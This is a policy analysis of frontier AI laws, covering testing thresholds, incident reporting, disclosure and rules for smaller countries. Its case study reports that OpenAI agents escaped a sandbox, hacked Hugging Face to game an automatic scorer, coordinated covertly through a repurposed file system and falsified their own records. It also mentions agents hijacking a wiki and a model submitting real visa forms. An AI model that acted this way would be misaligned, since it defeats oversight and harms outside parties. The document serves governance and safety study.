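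The rules would also have to set how much computing power the model may use during the test and how many attempts it gets. Suppose that Mythos Preview's true chance of completing the earlier British range was 30 per cent per attempt. A tester who tried three times would see three failures about a third of the time (0.7^3 = 0.34) and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do it. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing only failures falls below 3 per cent. Extra attempts are cheap, since twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, not counting staff.

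The law must then specify what a developer cannot do until the test is finished. Most proposals choose public release, which seems too late because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were being used inside the company. It would be safer to test before wide internal deployment, and again before release if the model has changed. A short deadline for the testers would prevent an open-ended delay. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it later that month.

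A false positive means extra paperwork for the developer and perhaps a few weeks' delay. A false negative means a dangerous model is released without the safeguards the law was meant to require. Once someone notices, the company can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can restrict one whose weights are public. This is a strong reason to copy OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard into law, at least for open-weight releases, so that an unclear result counts as a positive one. But a cautious tester can almost never rule anything out, so lawmakers would need to specify how much evidence is enough.

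A fixed score would also go out of date quickly. The institute measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete on its own, which is about the closest thing to a practical measure of autonomy in hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate three months earlier. At the faster rate, models would handle tasks about 14 times as long after 18 months, when most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start. Legislators would do better to describe the ability they fear and let a technical body choose and replace the tests.

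### Compute first, then testing

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and picks out models for closer examination. Ansari reaches much the same view. This approach keeps the early warning that compute gives and leaves the harder judgement to people who have tested the model.

The filter has to be low, because nobody would routinely test a model that falls below it. At 10^26 FLOP, the example model would not be tested until its later training, and the distilled one would not be tested at all. At 10^25, a regulator would have a few dozen models to test, from perhaps a dozen or two developers. That seems manageable, since a test costs little to run once it is built. Developers could then have light duties for models that did badly at hacking and other dangerous tasks, which would answer the complaint that a low threshold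 burdens developers of harmless models.

How a law combines its conditions matters as much as the conditions themselves. South Korea requires all three of its conditions, while China's export draft requires only one of three. Suppose each condition alone would identify 80 per cent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. Requiring all three would identify only 51 per cent (0.8^3), while requiring any one would identify over 99 per cent. Requiring only one would also cover many more harmless models, so it is better for deciding which models to test than which to restrict.

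Any filter will miss some models, so an authority needs the power to designate them individually. The EU's law comes closest to the full combination. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP after considering its test results, size or reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A reach criterion would help catch a popular distilled model, but not an obscure one that is good at hacking.

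Open-weight models are easier to test in one respect, because a public institute can download them without asking anyone. Testing at that point cannot prevent the release, but the institute can still warn hospitals and banks. The time for such warnings may be getting shorter. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models and found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that they might not match the frontier's more recent jumps.

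California could reconsider its trigger when the state's Department of Technology assesses the definition of a frontier model, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note it must do by 1 January 2027. The department could recommend testing from 10^25 FLOP while keeping the current threshold for developers' existing duties.

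## What gets disclosed, to whom and how fast

Once a developer meets a law's trigger, it must give information to the public, an authority, or both. The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction and status | Published safety framework | Model report | First incident report due | Independent evaluation | Whistleblower protection | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
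| European Union (in force) | Under the voluntary code | Technical documentation | 2 to 15 days, under the code | Under the code, with exceptions | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California (in force) | Large developers | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York (enacted, from January 2027) | Large developers | All frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
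| Illinois (enacted, from January 2027) | Large developers, from 2028 | All frontier developers | 72 hours in the signed Act, or 24 if danger is imminent | Yearly audit, from 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea (in force) | No, results go to the ministry | – | 24 hours, in a draft notice | No | – | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large developers | All frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | – | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
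| United Kingdom (no statute) | – | – | – | By agreement | – | None |
| Australia (announced) | Yes | – | "Rapidly", no figure yet | Yes | – | Not yet set |
| China (in force) | – | Assessment report, to officials only | – | No, companies test their own services | – | Set by other laws |
| Japan (in force) | – | – | – | – | – | None |
| Canada, Bill C-34 (proposed) | Plan for online harms only | – | – | Audits by the regulator | – | Fines |
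| Vietnam (in force, with grace periods) | – | – | Serious incidents reportable | Assessment of high-risk systems | – | Suspension of the system |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 (proposed) | – | Record of tests and remaining risks | Serious incidents reportable | – | – | R$50 million or 2% of revenue |

A dash means no such rule specific to AI developers is known. The Illinois deadline comes from the Act the governor signed in July 2026. CSIS gives 15 days, but its comparison ends in June. California's penalty comes from *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), which found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

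### Where nine frameworks agree and differ

The nine frameworks that CSIS compared agree on four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them.

The nine-out-of-nine agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. CSIS attributes it to the same companies, researchers and civil society groups working on many of these texts between 2023 and 2025. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was vice chair of a working group on the EU's code and co-wrote California's report on frontier policy. People who talk to each other for two years often end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. The comparison also included no Asian law, and South Korea's would have broken the pattern because it doesn't require publication.

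The frameworks differ on who has duties. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered developers, auditors and operators of computing clusters, while the laws of California and New York cover only developers. The frameworks also differ on independent evaluation. The EU's code requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find adequate experts. Few qualified evaluators exist, so the second exception could excuse many developers.

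The most important difference between incident-reporting rules is what they count as an incident. In the EU, a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and the code gives developers five days to report one. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The American state laws mostly require someone to have been injured. Michigan's bill would let the developer decide whether to report.

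### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it has since released, could hack. The researchers had switched off the filters that block risky cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents worked on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which its designers suspected were impossible.

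*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the activities leading up to the breach began in May. Agents turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 later took part in the attack. The most difficult 22 per cent of tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed.

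The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they also altered records of their own actions. Early accounts, including a California State Assembly hearing paper, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task without solving it as intended, but had no way to make the scorer accept their answers as legitimate.

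The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence implicating the company's own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

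The victim told the public about the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would therefore not have produced a report before about 20 July. As with the Medicare portal, a duty to report achieves little without a duty to monitor agents.

### Why California didn't require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

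Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how the law could miss such an event. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth is deception of the developer, which counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They thought the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

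Snow spoke 16 days before investigators published evidence that the agents had falsified their own records. That evidence makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not falsifying records. It is still debatable whether the breach showed a higher catastrophic risk, but the law names an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the dangers, and hundreds of agents had carried one out for days without their developer noticing.

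The officials' reading was reasonable given what they knew. But they needed an investigation to learn more, and the law didn't require a report that could have started one. Arnold and Llerena likewise object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law shouldn't make reporting depend on already having it.

### What the EU was told

OpenAI told the European Commission about the breach before it told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and went public the next day, so its notice was well within the five days the code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach. Anthropic also gave the Commission early notice of a separate case in which Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

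It is less clear that OpenAI had to give notice. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

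Early notice also didn't give the Commission everything it wanted. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Commission's AI Office found insufficient before sending formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office's first requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. California's incident reporting rules contain nothing similar, although the state's attorney general has announced his own investigation.

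### What the investigation established

OpenAI invited two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step written reasoning.

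This established how the agents communicated, roughly how many took part, and how they hid their activity. The finding about motive is a little less certain because it rests partly on what the agents wrote while working, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour. Still, the finding fits what the agents did, and it corrected a story that almost everyone had believed.

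The investigation did not establish whether OpenAI had behaved responsibly, or what it knew and when. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the researchers' work but said it barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures.

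Forlini points out that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. Those instructions matter because if they pushed the agents to succeed by any means, the attack would be less surprising and similar attacks would be easier to prevent.

### The breach under New York, Illinois and South Korean rules

No authority has ruled on how these other laws would treat the breach. The answers here are the author's reading of the texts and assume the rules had already applied in July.

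The incident probably became reportable in New York and Illinois, but only after the August findings. Both states' laws define a critical safety incident as California does, so the duty to report depends on whether there was deception. The falsified records probably satisfy that condition, and the scale of the attack is a fair argument that catastrophic risk was higher. A company's lawyers could still dispute both points. New York's law might also exclude a prototype that OpenAI used only outside the state.

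If the breach was reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more in a report than the date and a brief summary, so New York might have learned less from the official report than from OpenAI's website. The duty to report would matter more for a company that did not want to disclose a breach.

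The incident is probably not reportable in South Korea. Article 32 may not cover any system yet, and the prototype was an internal model that OpenAI wasn't providing to anyone. Even if the law covered the prototype, the draft notice seems to require that someone has been harmed. Access to a company's files might violate privacy or property rights, but OpenAI could argue that nobody in South Korea was affected.

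If the draft did apply, its 15-day deadline for explaining the cause would have been tight. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after finding the evidence, though it might have been able to give a rougher explanation by early August.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for a research organisation on AI governance, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for seven changes:

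1. make near misses reportable
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the industry

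Several of these would have helped in July. After Hugging Face disclosed an attack, the public didn't know for five days whose agents were behind it, and better tracing could have shortened that delay. Rules on preserving data matter more when agents can alter their own records, because investigators then need a copy that the agents couldn't reach.

The proposal on near misses will be the hardest to put into practice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If a developer carried out a billion agent runs and one in a million met that definition, that company alone would file 1,000 reports, too many for a small state office to examine closely.

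Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes an alternative that would require reports only of grave events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and leave reporting of near misses voluntary. Under that rule, reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary too. Voluntary reporting also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because disclosing failures brings more scrutiny than hiding them. A duty to report only unauthorised access and evasion of controls, as suggested for Australia, would cover such a breach. Developers could report other incidents as periodic totals, which Arnold and Llerena also suggest as a way to keep costs down.

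OpenAI wants a narrower version that would cover conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This definition fits the Hugging Face breach well but is a poor fit for two other recent incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages, which may not have put anything confidential at risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other, in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because the practice version of the form had failed to load. Nobody was harmed in the visa case, but a regulator would surely want to know about an agent that moves from a practice form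 to a real one.

Cost is a weak objection to a limited investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and helped produce a 91-page analysis. A full inquiry into what managers knew would take much longer, so it makes sense to reserve one for the worst cases. An authority should also set the dates and questions an investigation covers. If the developer chooses them, a compulsory investigation could have the same gaps as the voluntary one.

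Trade secrets are a better reason to keep an investigation confidential than to not hold one. The METR and Redwood researchers read raw transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and they state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted.

Fear of lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has partly done this by clarifying that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A safe harbour should go little further, if at all. It could reduce a fine for a company that reports promptly, but it shouldn't prevent a victim like Hugging Face from suing for its losses.

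None of this would catch every incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model might never hear about such an attack, so authorities also need a way to take reports from victims and security researchers.

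### What to publish and what to keep confidential

In California, safety frameworks and model reports are public, but incident reports are not. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with assessments of risk from internal use and reports by employees. Officials may share these documents with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

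There are good reasons for this. A detailed incident report could show attackers how to repeat the attack, and a company that expects its report to be made public will write as little as it can. In the published documents, redaction is likely to remove what an expert would most want to read, such as how a dangerous test worked or why a safeguard failed. The public can see that a company has a policy but often can't judge whether it is any good.

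An authority with the full text can judge it if its staff understand the material and it can share the text with others who need it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict such sharing, because acting on a national security risk will often be the federal government's job.

Unlike confidential reports, public disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes. If the METR and Redwood findings had gone only to an office in Sacramento, most people would still think the agents were stealing answers. Other developers would also have drawn the wrong lesson and might have protected their answer keys while ignoring their scorers.

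CircleID's *SAFE for whom*, a pilot's commentary on an AI incident reporting system, sensibly proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default. The developer could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't be the only judge of what is safe to publish. Affected outsiders need to hear as soon as the developer knows, before any lessons are published, because they may still have an intruder on their network.

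### What is known about compliance

There is very little public evidence that developers comply with these laws, partly because of confidentiality. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said its safety report had merely clarified ambiguous wording in its framework, according to Fortune (2026). The state would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

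The dispute shows why published frameworks are useful even when they are vague. An outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did and complain publicly. Outsiders cannot do this with incident reports that the government keeps confidential.

The record in the EU is mixed. OpenAI filed a formal report on the hijacked German wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, so the date would show whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. In the RubyGems case, the Commission knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's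 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This doesn't prove a violation, because the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Older evidence on voluntary promises isn't encouraging. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites a tracker that graded companies on the commitments they signed in Seoul. Anthropic received a B minus, and the other leading developers received a C or worse. Those grades predate California's law, so companies may have improved since.

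The US federal government has begun asking developers for incident reports, though no statute requires them. Hoefer reports that the White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Three agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

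## Fitting the rules to a country's institutions and economy

The US government can ask OpenAI for incident reports without a statute because OpenAI is an American company that needs the government's goodwill. Few other governments are in that position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. As of July 2026, only 22 per cent of the provisions it recorded were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposed a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its results.

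A small country could copy California's statute word for word and still have nobody able to judge developers' safety frameworks or collect the fines.

### Six features that change what a law can do

| Feature of the country | Why it matters | Choice it favours | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether frontier developers are based there | Officials can inspect a local company and courts can enforce orders against it | With local developers, duties on internal deployment; without them, a domestic representative | California's summaries of internal use; South Korea's representative |
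| Size of the market | Developers will do more work to stay in a large one | In a small market, accepting foreign filings and setting thresholds by local users or revenue | South Korea's user and revenue thresholds |
| Skill and staff of the regulator | Reports are useful only to people who understand them | With a small staff, shared testing among safety institutes | Britain's free testing software, which other institutes use |
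| Dependence on foreign models | Hospitals and businesses suffer if a model disappears | A power to suspend a service, without approval before release | Vietnam's suspension power |
| A model industry of its own | Local start-ups bear some of the costs | Support or exemptions for small firms | The lighter tier in New York and Illinois |
| How much ministries can set by decree | They can change figures quickly, in either direction | Duties in the statute, thresholds and deadlines in the decree | South Korea's decree and draft notice |

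A compute threshold is politically awkward to set in a country with its own model developers. Schwab and colleagues count Canada and France as having no frontier developer, because outside estimates put the models of Cohere and Mistral AI below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at that level would cover only foreign companies, who might call it protectionism, while a lower one might cover the leading local developer. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that large foreign firms said South Korea's rules discouraged innovation, while local firms said the law would burden them more than their foreign rivals.

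Mok also cites a start-up association's survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups, in which 98 per cent had no system for complying with the AI Basic Act and nearly half were unfamiliar with its details. Few of those firms could be near 10^26 FLOP, so the survey mostly concerns the Act's rules on labelling and high-impact uses. Guidance and money would help them more than a weaker frontier duty. The government is already giving 50 selected AI companies 600 million won each, 20 times the Act's maximum fine, though it intends the money for growth, not compliance.

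South Korea also shows the danger of leaving too much to a decree. Its decree added two conditions to the compute threshold, and as a result the safety duty may not cover any models. A statute could guard against this by requiring the ministry to publish the number of covered models every year.

Conditions on public purchasing suit almost any country, since a government can usually decide what its own hospitals and ministries buy without a new statute. They also work for open-weight models, because they bind the public body that runs the model. One of the South Korean bills would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain use purchasing to create demand for domestic evaluators, particularly for critical infrastructure. However, purchasing conditions don't affect models that only private companies use.

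### Accepting another country's filings

A country can let developers meet a local duty with a document they have already prepared for another government. New York and Illinois have similar clauses for equivalent federal rules. A country with a small market has more reason to do this, because a developer that had to write a separate framework for a few million customers might decide the market was not worth the effort.

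Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether one market's rules spread to others by themselves. One view is that they don't, because a company can release the same model everywhere and cheaply give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The opposing view is that they do, because the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would be expensive. The two views could both be right, since people in a small country may get Europe's safeguards without their country passing any law, while their government gets none of the evidence. Requiring developers to provide a copy of the European documents would cost them very little.

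The country should still list the required contents in its own law. If it only referred to California's statute and Congress overrode that statute, the duty would disappear in both places.

Other governments will find it harder to rely on California's incident reports. The state keeps them confidential, and its law doesn't mention sharing them with foreign governments. Its definition of an incident would also probably not cover a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. A government that wants to know about harm inside its borders therefore needs its own reporting duty.

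Copies of confidential documents also create a security risk, since every government that holds unredacted results from hacking tests is another target for thieves. A country without secure storage would do better to accept redacted copies and have its officials read the full versions at the developer's offices or a partner institute.

### Does regulation cost a country access to models?

Jonathan Reynolds's warning that a British law could deprive Britain of access to foreign models can be partly tested. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7 per cent reached the UK late or not at all. Of 68 such cases, it tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of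 computing power.

A country can therefore lose access because of regulation, but the main cause was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. This is only partly reassuring, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that OpenAI had cited the AI Act as a reason for a delay in 2024, before those duties applied.

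The companies' stated reasons for delaying products may not be the real ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect developers of delaying products to make a political point. If the policymakers are right, the figure of 56 is too high. Euronews (2025) describes regulation as a growing cause of delays but not the only one.

The delays hardly affected access to the most capable models. Britain never had to wait for whichever model ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use the model through its API from the start.

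The EU had more delays than Britain, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. A country that wants to keep access should therefore publish clear instructions before its duties start. South Korea hasn't done this for its safety duty.

The best-known delays have had several causes. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives the figures for Meta, Google and Apple, and *Trustworthiness of Legal Considerations for the Use of LLMs in Education* (2025) describes the Italian case. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) covers the two American restrictions on customers.

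| Product | Who lost access or waited | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | 31 days | Ban over privacy |
| Meta's chatbots in its messaging apps | EU | 18 months | Regulation |
| Google's AI Overviews | EU | Nine months, then only eight member states at first | Regulation |
| Apple Intelligence | EU | Until the iOS 18.4 update | Competition law, according to Apple |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | All customers | Two weeks, then a limited release | US government directive |
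| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers the US administration hadn't approved | OpenAI expected weeks | US government request |
| New models for testing before release | Britain's AI Security Institute | 17 days | White House request |

Apple's case concerned the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, rather than AI safety. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* explains that the company objected to the act.

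None of this evidence comes from a small market. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain almost 70 million, so a developer has strong reasons to put up with their rules. Mok thinks strict rules are risky for a country of South Korea's size, and points out that foreign companies moved many of their servers to neighbouring countries after South Korea adopted a "sender pays" rule for internet traffic. But that rule charged companies more as their traffic grew, whereas a safety framework costs about the same however many people use the model.

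### Cuts by the supplier's own government

The June 2026 export control directive targeted foreign users, but Anthropic complied by taking Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for everyone. O'Brien reports that two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

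A country would have lost access to Mythos 5 on the same day whether or not it had AI rules. Britain had no frontier AI statute in September, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British institute. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

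GovAI found that developers didn't delay or withhold any public release in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. That seems right for the most capable models, which are the ones a frontier law targets.

Governments have drawn different lessons from this. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the Anthropic shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a few models (Stan (2026), *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, said export controls could return at any time and that the country must keep its ability to build frontier models (Nam (2026), *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). But building models is expensive, and Ha acknowledged doubts about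 whether South Korea's could compete. A smaller country could more easily require public bodies to have a second supplier ready, perhaps an open-weight model on their own servers.

### A joint standard among middle powers

If a developer would give up one small country's market rather than follow its rules, several countries could adopt the same standard, so that refusing it would mean losing all their markets.

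Canada made the most prominent proposal. In mid-September 2026 Carney said a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, would make sense. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). The board would evaluate models before release. The idea had come up at the G7 summit in June, where OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum for countries to set standards and Carney also drew the comparison to the Financial Stability Board, according to Hemmadi (2026).

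The Financial Stability Board has no power to enforce its recommendations. Its members carry them out through their own laws and regulators, and would have to do the same for AI. Canada's pending bill covers chatbots and would not give its regulator a clear right to test a frontier model. When reporters asked AI minister Solomon whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to that bill and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

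Canada and 19 other countries called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". On the same day, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)).

A smaller group has promised more. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, with a shared public repository. The companies also accepted safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. The word "recognized" helps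 small countries, which could recognise a partner's standard without writing their own.

The six countries together have about 140 million people, so a country of 20 million that joined would be part of a market eight times its size. But three of the six already apply EU law, so the declaration adds less leverage than that figure implies. The original signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI, or the American and British governments.

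Schwab and colleagues discuss the sceptic Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. He is right about Washington, and no joint standard would have kept Mythos 5 online. But a developer deciding whether to hand over test results is in a different position, because refusing would lose it revenue. To secure those results, the standard has to be binding. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes this case and adds that governments and civil society should help write the standard.

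### What the rules cost

Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, but he gives no figure. He assumes that only a few large companies train such models. Few monetary estimates exist, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the cost.

In a small country, the extra cost of compliance should be compared with the developer's local revenue rather than its development cost, because the developer has paid for training whether or not it sells there. If a representative, local lawyers and translation cost $1 million a year, a developer with a million local subscribers paying $20 a month would spend about 0.4 per cent of its $240 million annual local revenue on compliance. With 5,000 subscribers, it would spend 83 per cent of its $1.2 million.

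This gives a way to set a revenue threshold:

R = F / s

Here R is the threshold, F is the fixed yearly cost of complying, and s is the largest share of local revenue that the country will let compliance take. If F is $1 million and s is 5 per cent, R is $20 million.

The obvious comparison for the regulator is Britain's institute, whose funding of £80 million a year comes to a little under £800,000 for each of its more than 100 technical specialists. If costs rise in proportion to staff, a team of fifteen would cost up to £12 million a year, or 60 pence per person in a country of 20 million. A small team could spend less by borrowing tests, but it would still need secure computers and salaries that compete with industry. New York plans to divide its office's costs among developers. If the country divided a £12 million bill among ten developers, each would pay £1.2 million, more than the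 assumed cost of compliance, so taxpayers should probably cover most of it.

### A country of 20 million with a testing team of fifteen

A country of 20 million people might have a testing team of fifteen and no frontier developer. Its ministries and hospitals might use foreign models, and a few start-ups might adapt them.

The country first has to decide whether developers need approval before releasing a model. If its regulator has fifteen testers, the country should not require approval, because every release would wait in a queue. The regulator would instead have the power to suspend a service that proved dangerous. The country would get new models sooner, but the regulator could not stop a dangerous one before its first use.

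The law could cover any company that offers a model in the country if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and let the regulator designate others. Developers already calculate this figure for the EU, so using it would add almost no work. But the country would be relying on a number it can't check, and it would have little power over a foreign laboratory that only publishes weights.

A country's regulator should accept safety frameworks and model reports written for the EU or California if they contain what the country's own law requires. This saves the regulator from designing its own forms and gives developers little reason to leave. But these documents will describe the risks that matter to EU or Californian regulators, and may not mention the country at all.

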